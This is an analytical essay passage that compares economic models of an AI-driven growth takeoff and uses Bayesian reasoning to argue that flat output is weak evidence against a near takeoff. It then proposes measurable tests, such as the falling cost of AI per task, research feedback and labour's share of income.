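The models of AI growth differ in what they predict before the change:

| Model | Output and productivity | Capital's share of income | Cost of AI per finished task | Effect of AI on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
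| AI becomes cheaper than workers | Usual growth | Roughly constant | Falls towards the wage | No prediction |
| Machines build machines | Close to usual growth while labour is still needed | Rises towards 100% in the machines' supply chain | Falls for physical work too | No prediction |
| AI research sustains its own acceleration | Usual growth | Little change outside AI companies | Falls, perhaps only for research | Each improvement in AI speeds up research more |
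| Capital gradually replaces labour (Nordhaus) | Growth rises slowly at first | Rises for decades | Falls steadily | No prediction |
| Hyperbolic growth, without a threshold | Growth rises as the economy gets larger | No prediction | No prediction | Research effort grows with output |
| Weak links, without an early takeoff | Close to usual growth | Changes slowly | Stays above the wage for essential tasks | Small, even if AI does much of the work |

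In any of these models, long-term interest rates could move before the change if investors foresaw it, but theory no longer clearly predicts whether they would rise or fall. Task horizons and AI adoption could rise in all of the models, so neither can show which model is right.

The table supports the claim that output can show no sign of a coming takeoff. Hansen and Prescott's economy is the clearest case, since a technology has no effect on anything until it is used. The claim is weaker for AI, because nobody knows whether an AI takeoff would follow such a model. If growth is hyperbolic or capital gradually replaces labour, growth should accelerate somewhat before the takeoff. Even if the economy is heading for a sharp threshold, AI would probably become profitable in some industries well before others, and these early gains might together be large enough to see.

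Flat output is thus somewhat less likely before a takeoff than otherwise, and Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose someone gives a takeoff in the near future a 20% chance. They think it 85% likely that a takeoff would come without warning, in which case flat output beforehand has a probability of 0.98, the same as if no takeoff were coming. If the approach would be visible, they give flat output a probability of 0.45. Overall, flat output before a takeoff then has a probability of 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.45, or about 0.90. After seeing flat output, their belief should be

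(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.187

or about 19%. The argument is therefore wrong to say that flat output is no evidence, but right that it is weak evidence. Someone who was certain that the approach would be visible should lower their belief from 20% to about 10%. Much of the disagreement about what today's growth figures mean is really about which model applies.

Each further year of usual growth would have less effect, because most of the uncertainty is about the model, and another such year adds little information about that. If the forecast has a deadline, the passing of time also lowers the probability. Suppose the 20% refers to a takeoff within ten years and is spread evenly over them. If five years pass without one, half of that probability is gone, and the chance of a takeoff in the remaining five should fall to 11%, even if output gives no warning of one.

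The argument also gives no reason to expect a takeoff. Output was flat in 1500 too, three centuries before growth took off, so anyone who thinks a takeoff is close needs other evidence.

### What would count against the claim

A claim that AI is close to a threshold is a claim about costs or feedback, so measurements of these could show it to be wrong. Critics can object that a theory compatible with both flat and rising output is unfalsifiable, which would be a serious fault if output were the only thing one could measure.

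For the profitability threshold, the most important indicator is how fast the cost of completing a task with AI falls. If AI now costs 100 times the wage a worker would earn for the same task, it will become cheaper than the worker in just under three years if its cost falls fivefold a year, or in about 25 years if its cost falls by a sixth a year. If the decline slowed that much across many kinds of work and stayed slow through several generations of models, that would be strong evidence against an early takeoff, whatever had happened to output.

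Evidence on the feedback threshold would come from trials in which each new generation of models adds less to research than the last. Anthropic's measure of automation allows a further test. With ρ at −1, research should be about five times as fast once AI does 80% of the work at almost no cost. If Claude led 80% of the company's research and its pace had still not doubled, either "leading" the work would mean little or the remaining human tasks would be slowing research more than the formula assumes.

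Labour's share of income in the AI supply chain would be the evidence on whether machines are building machines. If the industry grew tenfold and labour's share stayed the same, each dollar of AI would still require as much spending on people as before. The industry could keep growing for a time by hiring workers from elsewhere, but labour would still limit its growth.

Someone who believes a takeoff is near can always explain bad results by saying the threshold is a little further away. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance which measurement they rely on, what value it should reach and by when. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2028, AI will complete half of a fixed list of month-long office tasks for less than a worker's wage, including the cost of checking the work. If the cost were still ten times the wage by then, the prediction would have failed,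 even if output growth had stayed at 2% a year.
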